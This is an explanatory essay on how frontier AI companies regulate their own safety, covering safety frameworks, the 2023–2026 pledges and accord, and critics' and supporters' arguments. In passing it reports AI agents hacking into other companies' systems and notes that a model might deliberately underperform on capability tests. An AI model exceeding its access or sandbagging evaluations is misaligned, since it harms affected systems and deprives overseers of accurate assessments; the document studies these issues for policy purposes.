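# Self-regulation of frontier AI safety: its structural weaknesses and the replies of its supporters

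## How AI companies came to regulate their own safety

Self-regulation means that an industry or a company writes, applies and enforces the rules on its own conduct. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, it is the main control on the safety of frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google largely decide for themselves which dangers to look for, run most of the tests, and judge whether the results allow a release. They usually set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its frontier models.

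"Severe" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The frameworks deal with risks such as AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and developers losing control of their models. They mostly leave everyday harms, such as false or biased answers, to other policies and laws.

### Degrees of self-regulation

Any system of rules involves at least three jobs: writing the rules, checking whether people follow them, and acting when they do not. Under pure self-regulation, the company does all of this itself. Other arrangements give some of the work to outsiders, and they can be roughly ranked by how much.

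Voluntary pledges are at one end of the range of self-regulation. A company announces what it will do, and if it breaks the pledge, it answers to its customers, its staff and the press, but no authority can enforce it. External audits are a little further along. The company still writes the rules, but an outside body checks whether it meets a stated standard. How much an audit adds depends on who chose the standard and who can read the result.

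Supervised self-regulation is in the middle of the scale. Private bodies write or apply the detailed rules, and a public authority oversees them. American stockbrokers work under such a system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by fees from brokerage firms, writes rules and fines its members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves those rules and can overturn the penalties. Binding rules with a public enforcer are at the far end of the scale. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials and approved it.

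Real arrangements usually combine self-regulation with government regulation. A statute may require a company to follow a safety framework that the company wrote itself. A voluntary scheme may also have a legal backstop, a law that applies or a regulator that can step in when self-regulation fails. The word "voluntary" can therefore obscure who writes the rules and who enforces them, so it usually helps to identify both.

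### Inside a safety framework

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company has revised it several times since, with a major rewrite in 2026, but the original shows the main components clearly, and most later frameworks contain some version of them.

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes. It defined these as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. For example, a person might misuse the model to build a weapon, or the model might cause such harm by acting on its own.

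A safety framework also sets danger thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic arranged its thresholds as a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its 2023 models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do without a language model, or if it showed early signs of being able to operate autonomously. Deciding whether an increase in risk is substantial takes a good deal of judgement.

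Anthropic promised to test whether a model had reached the threshold each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic also promised to test at least every three months, because fine-tuning or better tools can make a model more capable after its main training is over.

The threshold matters only because crossing it requires safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as a misuse filter, protection against theft of the model, or a delay in release. For a level 3 model, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminals without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised not to release such a model until its misuse controls had withstood expert attackers, and to pause training if the safeguards were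 not ready in time.

Finally, a safety framework needs someone to read the test results and decide what to do. Anthropic gave a member of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of ensuring that the company followed the policy. The board of directors had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up with the power to elect some of its directors. A safety framework is a case of self-regulation more because no public authority takes part in these decisions than because of the quality of its thresholds or tests.

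An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model crosses a stated danger threshold. For example, a company might promise that if its tests find that a model can guide a person with no biology training through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until filters reliably block that help. While no model can do this, the promise costs little beyond the testing. Once a model can, the promise may become expensive, because the company has to hold back a finished product while its rivals sell theirs.

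If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can sign the same text. Someone who thinks a model that meets the condition is decades away gives up nothing by agreeing, and someone who expects one next year gets a commitment in advance. But these commitments rely heavily on the test for the condition. If the testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has, the promised response is never triggered.

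### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Government was involved from the start, mostly by bringing the companies together. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

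The signatories promised, among other things, internal and external "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find out how it could cause harm. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text of the commitments, limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, which excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

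The pledges were supposed to serve until binding law replaced them. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but the legislation did not pass. As PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts, Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, leaving no law to replace the pledges.

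The July commitments required signatories to test their models but did not specify any test result that would require them to hold a model back. The companies' own frameworks specified such results, starting with Anthropic's policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that May, the practice of these few companies became a shared promise at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy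 a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments were strong on paper, but they let each company choose its own thresholds.

At least twelve companies have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The frameworks use different terms, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether two companies' thresholds mark the same danger. Anthropic wrote of AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rated capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels".

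Some laws now require companies to publish a framework and follow it. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying that law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government kept its voluntary approach under Trump. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. In early August, a meeting between the administration and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy around this framework.

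By then, several incidents had made AI safety a more urgent subject. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Some developers were also calling for a slower pace, most insistently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

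On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document, which Trump then posted on Truth Social. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general; the accord is not limited to systems more intelligent than humans. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the commitments of July 2023, did not sign the accord.

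The accord rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". From there it goes on to "four layers of controls and audits", whose wording Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces at some length:

- **Internal controls.** Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a plain reference to the incidents of the summer.
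- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any faults.
- **An external auditor.** Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls from outside.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

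This arrangement is similar to the way listed companies control their accounts, except that financial auditors apply accounting standards set by bodies outside the company. Under the accord, an AI auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices, so shared standards may follow, but they did not exist when the companies signed.

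The accord also differs in kind from the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, because in it the companies promised a way of organising oversight. None of its four layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to hold back a model after a bad result. The layers could in principle make a company's existing if-then commitments more credible. If a company's framework is weak, however, they would mainly confirm that the company was following it.

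The accord also sets no penalty for a breach. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but the administration announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

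The companies are still subject to the law. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action in California over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the plaintiffs rely on a state statute against computer intrusion. But a court in such a case decides whether the company broke the general law, not whether it kept the promises it made at the White House, and the accord gives nobody the power to rule on those promises.

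The accord's signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). They added that they would carry out the measures whether or not the law required them. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies did.

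The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to convene the independent board committee to review compliance. The timetable lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX has absorbed.

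These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the dates are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have little to audit against.

Reactions to the accord followed an older argument with broadly three positions. Critics hold that rules companies write and enforce for themselves have built-in weaknesses. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks. Supporters consider voluntary frameworks the best tool available for a technology that changes this fast. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,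 written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but found that it left questions open. A third group would still use the companies' expertise to write the rules, but under a public authority with the power to inspect and punish.

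## The critics' case: why company-written safety rules are thought structurally weak

Most versions of the critics' case contain the same three complaints. Watchorn and Frederiksen, the vice chair and a board member of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, list them: AI companies have no standardised danger thresholds, their commercial incentives discourage caution, and governments have a blind spot about the companies' safety decisions.

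Critics write that there is no shared or enforceable definition of a critical AI capability, so each company can change how it defines, scores or tests for a risk. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), two companies with different thresholds might test very similar models, and one might hold its model back while the other releases its own, without either breaking its own rules. Meta's framework, for instance, called for safeguards only when a model had every capability that a threat scenario required, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them.

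Critics argue that companies have an incentive to revise their safety frameworks when an important new model is over a threshold, because revising the framework is often easier than delaying the model. When companies do this, Watchorn and Frederiksen write, "safety criteria adapt to the product". Their example is Google, which redefined its cyberattack threshold two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro.

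The blind spot is a lack of regulatory visibility, meaning that a public authority can learn too little about a company's models, tests, incidents and rule changes. Suppose a company moves a model from "high risk" to "low risk". If the government does not require the company to explain changes to its framework, officials cannot tell whether the model became safer or the company loosened its definition. California's SB 53 and similar laws close part of this gap by requiring companies to publish their frameworks.

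### Why critics call the weakness structural

Critics call the weakness structural because they blame the arrangement rather than the people in it. A single company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and profits from the release. Testers must judge how long to spend trying to draw out a dangerous ability, and managers must judge whether a borderline score counts. Honest people could settle such questions either way, but if a valuable release depends on the answers, they may consistently choose the ones that allow it.

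In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher argued that commitments weaken under competition because companies judge their own performance against their own rules, "not because the people involved are negligent". She wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records when AI companies change or break their safety policies.

Her strongest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but added that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence beyond the word of the company that made the decisions.

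The same reasoning applies when a company behaves cautiously. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes the decision as a reminder of how much the public depends on a few executives' discretion. A different chief executive could have released the model, and no outside rule would have prevented it.

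In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht used this kind of argument to predict that responsible scaling policies "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts their reasoning, training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and suppliers who provide the money and computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Even a company founded out of concern for safety must therefore act much like a profit maximiser, or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

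Events have partly supported this argument. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", which is close to the mechanism that Hermle and Leicht described. The word "easily" is harder to defend, because the promise lasted almost two and a half years and Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version instead of abandoning it. Taken literally, the argument also implies that firms in competitive markets never keep voluntary promises for long if those promises put them at a disadvantage. That seems too strong, since a firm may keep such a promise because its managers believe in it or because breaking it would lose the trust of staff and customers.

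### How the concerns reinforce one another

The three complaints are worse in combination than separately, and a simple inequality shows why. Suppose a company's new model scores slightly above a danger threshold, and the company considers raising the threshold. Let *B* be what it gains by releasing the model on time, *R* the damage to its reputation if outsiders realise what it has done, and *p* the probability that they do. If nothing else matters to the company, raising the threshold pays whenever

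*B* > *p* × *R*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is $1 billion and *R* is $5 billion. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, the expected damage is $2.5 billion, and the company is better off leaving the threshold alone. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage falls to $0.5 billion, and the company gains by raising the threshold.

A shared threshold would keep *p* high, because any departure from it would stand out. Without one, the change looks like a routine update. A regulator with access to the test results might still catch it, but otherwise has to take the company's description on trust. As *p* approaches zero, even a company with a strong reputation can expect to lose almost nothing by moving the threshold. Competition adds to *B*, since customers may go to a rival while a model's release is delayed. Each unexplained revision also makes the frameworks harder to compare,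 so the next revision is even less likely to be noticed.

The inequality leaves out other restraints on companies, including lawsuits, staff who might resign, and the fear of a disaster traced to their own model. *p* is also above zero today. Watchorn and Frederiksen could describe Google's revision because Google had published both versions of its framework. They could not establish whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold, so they claim only that it may have. Outsiders can often see that a rule has changed, but they find it much harder to tell whether the change let a model pass that would have failed the old rule.

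Critics also doubt partial repairs because the problems are linked. External audits are the most popular proposal, and Gallagher agrees that self-evaluation does not work, but an audit adds little if the company has written itself a weak standard. A shared threshold without inspection would still leave each company to decide whether its own model had crossed it.

Critics therefore tend to want some authority from outside the industry, though they differ on how much. The White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work, according to *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published three days after the signing. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) would give self-regulatory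 bodies a narrow role within public regulation. Steele also worries about rules that favour a few incumbent companies.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a broader objection. Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." The Brookings Institution, which published both pieces, discloses that its donors include Google, Amazon and Meta, companies Wheeler wants to restrain.

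Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Midas Project campaign on these issues, and their choice of examples reflects that. But campaigners are not the only ones who think voluntary rules are insufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early advocate of such policies expected good ones to reduce risk dramatically but did not consider them a substitute for regulation.

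### The charge of false confidence

Some critics think the frameworks would be inadequate even if companies followed them fully. Soon after the first scaling policies appeared, the essay *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* argued that they lacked basic parts of risk management and understated the dangers.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer develop the charge in detail in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series that presents contributors' own views. The essay covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced. Collman, Rogero and Brewer believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding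 would most likely cause a disaster, so they start from a far higher estimate of the danger than the companies do.

The critics' main technical point is that a test result is only a lower limit on what a model can do. Testers may miss an ability because they didn't use the right prompt, tool or extra training, and a capable model might also underperform on purpose. The critics argue that several frameworks nevertheless treat the result as an upper limit.

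The authors also object that the frameworks mostly guard against dangers already identified. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its policy's commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. The same policy called for a convincing case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

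Some critics would have each company estimate its chances of failing to foresee, detect, or contain a dangerous capability, and then the risk that remains after all safeguards. They point to NASA, which often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure along with the levels of risk at which it would stop. None of the five frameworks sets out a process for producing such estimates.

One reply is that the numbers would be guesses, and a precise-looking guess can create false confidence of its own. Collman and colleagues accept this possibility but want the numbers published so that others can criticise them. A more serious difficulty is that much of this criticism would apply equally to a government agency's framework, which would have to rely on the same imperfect tests. It counts against self-regulation in particular only if companies have a special reason to avoid the calculation. Collman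 and colleagues think they do, because an honest estimate of total risk could frighten investors and prompt lawmakers to intervene. This is plausible, but they offer it mainly as a suspicion.

### The charge of narrow scope

The frameworks focus on catastrophe and leave out most social and economic harm. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, objects to companies having so much influence over that choice. The article discusses a June 2026 policy paper in which Google proposed a special regulatory body for frontier models, building partly on its own safety framework, and argued that existing law could generally deal with the harms of everyday AI systems.

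Gondwe argues that existing laws usually require a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution, and that many AI harms lack at least one of these. A chatbot that summarises a local newspaper's reporting may draw readers and advertising away from the paper without clearly copying any one article. When an employer uses software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, each decision may look minor even though together they change who holds power at work.

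In the frameworks' defence, they are narrow by design. An if-then commitment needs a testable condition, and it is easier to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon than whether it is slowly weakening local journalism. Leaving out social harm does not show that the frameworks fail against catastrophic risks, but it fits the structural argument, because a company has little reason to write a threshold for its own market power. The two criticisms are also in tension, since Collman and colleagues want companies to take extreme and unfamiliar dangers more seriously, while Gondwe worries that attention to dramatic threats makes ordinary harms harder to see.

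### What the argument assumes

The structural case rests on several factual claims, which supporters of self-regulation dispute to very different degrees:

- Companies set their own thresholds and can change them alone. Hardly anyone denies this, but supporters interpret the changes more kindly, as companies learning about a new technology. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead.
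- A company's own tests are not enough. Leading companies now largely concede this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company wrote that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules.
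- Commercial pressure changes safety decisions. Supporters dispute this much more. Karnofsky acknowledged the pressure but not the effect, and a serious accident could cost a company more than a delay would.
- Outsiders cannot tell a sound revision from a self-serving one. Supporters can answer that companies publish their frameworks and many of their test results. Critics want the reasons for each change and the results under the old rule as well.
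- Voluntary rules cannot work without compulsion. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, takes a milder view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026): self-regulation can be effective, provided that the industry collaborates with government and others.
- An outside body would do the job better. Critics need this claim if they want to replace self-regulation, though not if they only want to show that it is weak. Ayobami, who favours binding rules, concedes that the companies are currently better placed than regulators to evaluate their models. According to Tech Policy Press, most researchers capable of doing so work for the companies, and a federal review under strong industry influence would be no improvement.

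## The supporters' case: why voluntary frameworks are thought the best available tool

Supporters of voluntary frameworks accept that companies have mixed motives and that tests are imperfect, but they mostly argue that a detailed law written now, by people with less information, would probably be worse. Some also think voluntary practice is the quickest route to a good law. Their case is stronger on what to do first than on what should happen when a company breaks its commitments.

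### What the first scaling policies were for

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. By his account, the policies had three goals. The first was to create a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to a level of capability would hurry to build the safeguard, if only to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. The second was to try out practices that regulators could later require. The third was to build agreement about which risks are real and what would reduce them.

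None of these goals requires an unbreakable promise. Fear of embarrassment can motivate a company that is free to change its policy, and lawmakers can copy a practice even if the company that invented it later drops it. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

Some people who dealt with Anthropic at the time remember it differently, saying employees described the policy to them as a binding commitment. Anthropic did promise in the 2023 text to pause if safeguards were not ready. The disagreement affects how one judges the later revisions. A company that loosens its framework after two years has broken a promise if the framework was a commitment, but may simply have learned something if it was a spur and a trial run.

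Karnofsky's best example of the forcing function is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Staff then had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partner platforms to run the classifiers too. Many of those people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. This is one insider's judgement about one company, but it is a specific case in which a voluntary rule seems to have changed what a company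 did.

### Knowledge of the systems

The jailbreak work also illustrates the argument from expertise. A regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block help with chemical weapons, but it could hardly have known in advance which filters would block that help without making the product useless to chemists.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says several features of frontier AI make it hard to assess from a distance. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to check. Biological knowledge that helps with drug discovery may also help someone make a weapon. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, but AI developers have little such history, so they work with outside experts to map how an attacker might use abilities that models do not yet have.

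Critics can accept all of this and still object that knowing a system well does not entitle a company to decide how much danger the public should bear. The Forum partly agrees, writing that settling acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires "inclusive public discourse". Expertise is a good reason to let companies design tests and safeguards, but a much weaker one to let them choose their own risk tolerance, the highest level of risk they will accept.

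### Speed, and the danger of fixing the wrong rule

A company can rewrite its framework in far less time than a legislature usually needs to amend a statute. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allow a company's approach to evolve with the science, provided that the company publishes its reasons. The technology has changed a great deal. Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

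Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made the most developed argument against early, prescriptive rules. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. But he thinks people are still far from understanding "the shape of the problem", and that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that companies and officials arrange themselves around an early rule, which then becomes hard to undo. His example is open-source AI, which he thinks could plausibly reduce imbalances of power that AI companies might otherwise create. If he is right, a law restricting open models today could rule out a remedy before anyone knew it was needed.

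Non-prescriptive rules lower this risk because they ask a company to explain how it handles a danger but let it choose the method. Ball still holds AI companies responsible for reducing some harms that experts have already discussed at length, and he mocks the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* discusses one of Ball's posts and describes the same tension between a strong case against broad advance regulation and risks in cybersecurity and biology that are hard to dismiss.

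California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that may age badly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but warns that the threshold will become a less accurate measure of capability. According to the article, algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. Even at that pace, after four years a developer could match the capability of a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model while still covering the old one.

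Critics reply that this is an argument for a better law. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that Congress can take years to update a statute even when most people want the change. It proposes that Congress let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers and what they must report. SB 53 also avoids writing a bad test into law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain their own.

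A company that can tighten its rules in a month can also loosen them that quickly, possibly just before a launch. The Seoul text's only safeguard against this is the duty to publish reasons, and no authority judges whether those reasons are good.

### Whether regulation favours large firms

Supporters also argue that heavy regulation protects the companies it constrains. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, note the worry that a highly regulated market is harder for start-ups to enter and so leaves a few big companies dominant. A compliance department costs a start-up a larger share of its revenue than it costs a developer with billions in revenue.

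The argument is stronger against uniform rules than against laws with a size threshold, such as SB 53, which requires frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large firms can also entrench themselves through self-regulation if they write the industry standard that smaller rivals then have to meet. Smaller companies' complaints about the secretive voluntary framework of August 2026 suggest that this is a real concern.

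### A floor for law and a race to the top

Karnofsky's second goal, trying out practices for later use in law, has the most evidence behind it. He observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a safety measure without slowing the industry much, so they find it easier to require what companies already do. He hoped voluntary practices would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, though they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

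Anthropic says its policy and similar ones informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Still, Karnofsky himself does not think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. So far they have mostly required companies to have a framework.

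According to the race-to-the-top argument, when one developer publishes a strict policy, its rivals may feel pressure to match it, because staff, customers and journalists can then compare the companies' policies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons.

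The timing fits this story, but several governments were also pressing companies on safety in late 2023, and Britain held an international summit that November, so some of the frameworks might have appeared anyway. Comparing frameworks also works poorly when each company defines its thresholds differently. Karnofsky now puts less weight on competition over the wording of policies. He expects instead that a few companies with committed staff will do something visibly good, and that others will then feel they have to match it. This seems more realistic, but it depends on those companies staying committed, and rivals can also copy a visible retreat.

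### A formal model of voluntary commitment

Han and colleagues tested whether voluntary commitments can outperform blanket regulation, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy those who do well. In their model, developers from a population meet in pairs and race for a large prize, such as control of a new market. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster by a factor *s*. If a developer who skips precautions wins, a disaster wipes out everything it gained with probability *d*.

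The prize is so large that other gains and costs hardly matter. Two developers who both skip precautions reach it *s* times as fast as two careful ones, and keep it with probability 1 − *d*. As a group, developers therefore do better by skipping precautions whenever

*s* × (1 − *d*) > 1.

In the paper's main example *s* is 1.5, so skipping precautions is best for the group if *d*, the chance of disaster, is below a third. But a developer racing a careful rival has more reason to skip them, because it can win the whole prize. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads unless *d* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but competition leads them to skip precautions. Above 78%, caution spreads without intervention.

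Blanket regulation in this model slows down every developer that skips precautions. It can fix the problem in the middle range, but if the penalty is strong and easy to apply, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low range, where such risks benefit developers as a group. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would need to know the speed and risk of a new technology in advance.

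Han and colleagues add a stage before the race in which two developers can agree to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and it then slightly reduces each developer's payoff in every round to represent the options it has given up. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty. If a developer agrees and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A partner that does this also loses some of its own speed.

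With this option, developers that openly refuse to commit dominate when risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that commit, keep their word and punish cheats dominate. They take precautions only with a partner that has also committed, so a rival gains no advantage over them by refusing to commit. At higher risk, developers that take precautions without any agreement dominate.

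Voluntary commitment therefore beats blanket regulation when the risk is low and penalties would stifle useful work, and across much of the middle range of risk when punishing is costly. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to know which situation applies. If everyone knew that the risk was very high, the model would give little reason to prefer it.

In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own gains but hurts nobody else, so a nearly one-in-three chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. In the catastrophes that safety frameworks deal with, most of the damage would fall on outsiders. Including that damage in the model would shrink the range in which unrestricted risk-taking is best, possibly to almost nothing.

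"Voluntary" in the paper's title means that developers choose freely whether to make a commitment. The commitment binds them once they have made it, and the researchers expect legal contracts to enforce it. When punishment is inefficient, some developers cheat by signing the agreement and then skipping precautions. If a cheat had refused to sign, a partner that is careful only under an agreement would have raced it at full speed, and the two would have split the prize. By signing falsely, the cheat gets the partner to slow down and takes the whole prize. With no penalty, a false promise roughly doubles the prize the cheat can expect, while signing reduces its payoff only slightly.

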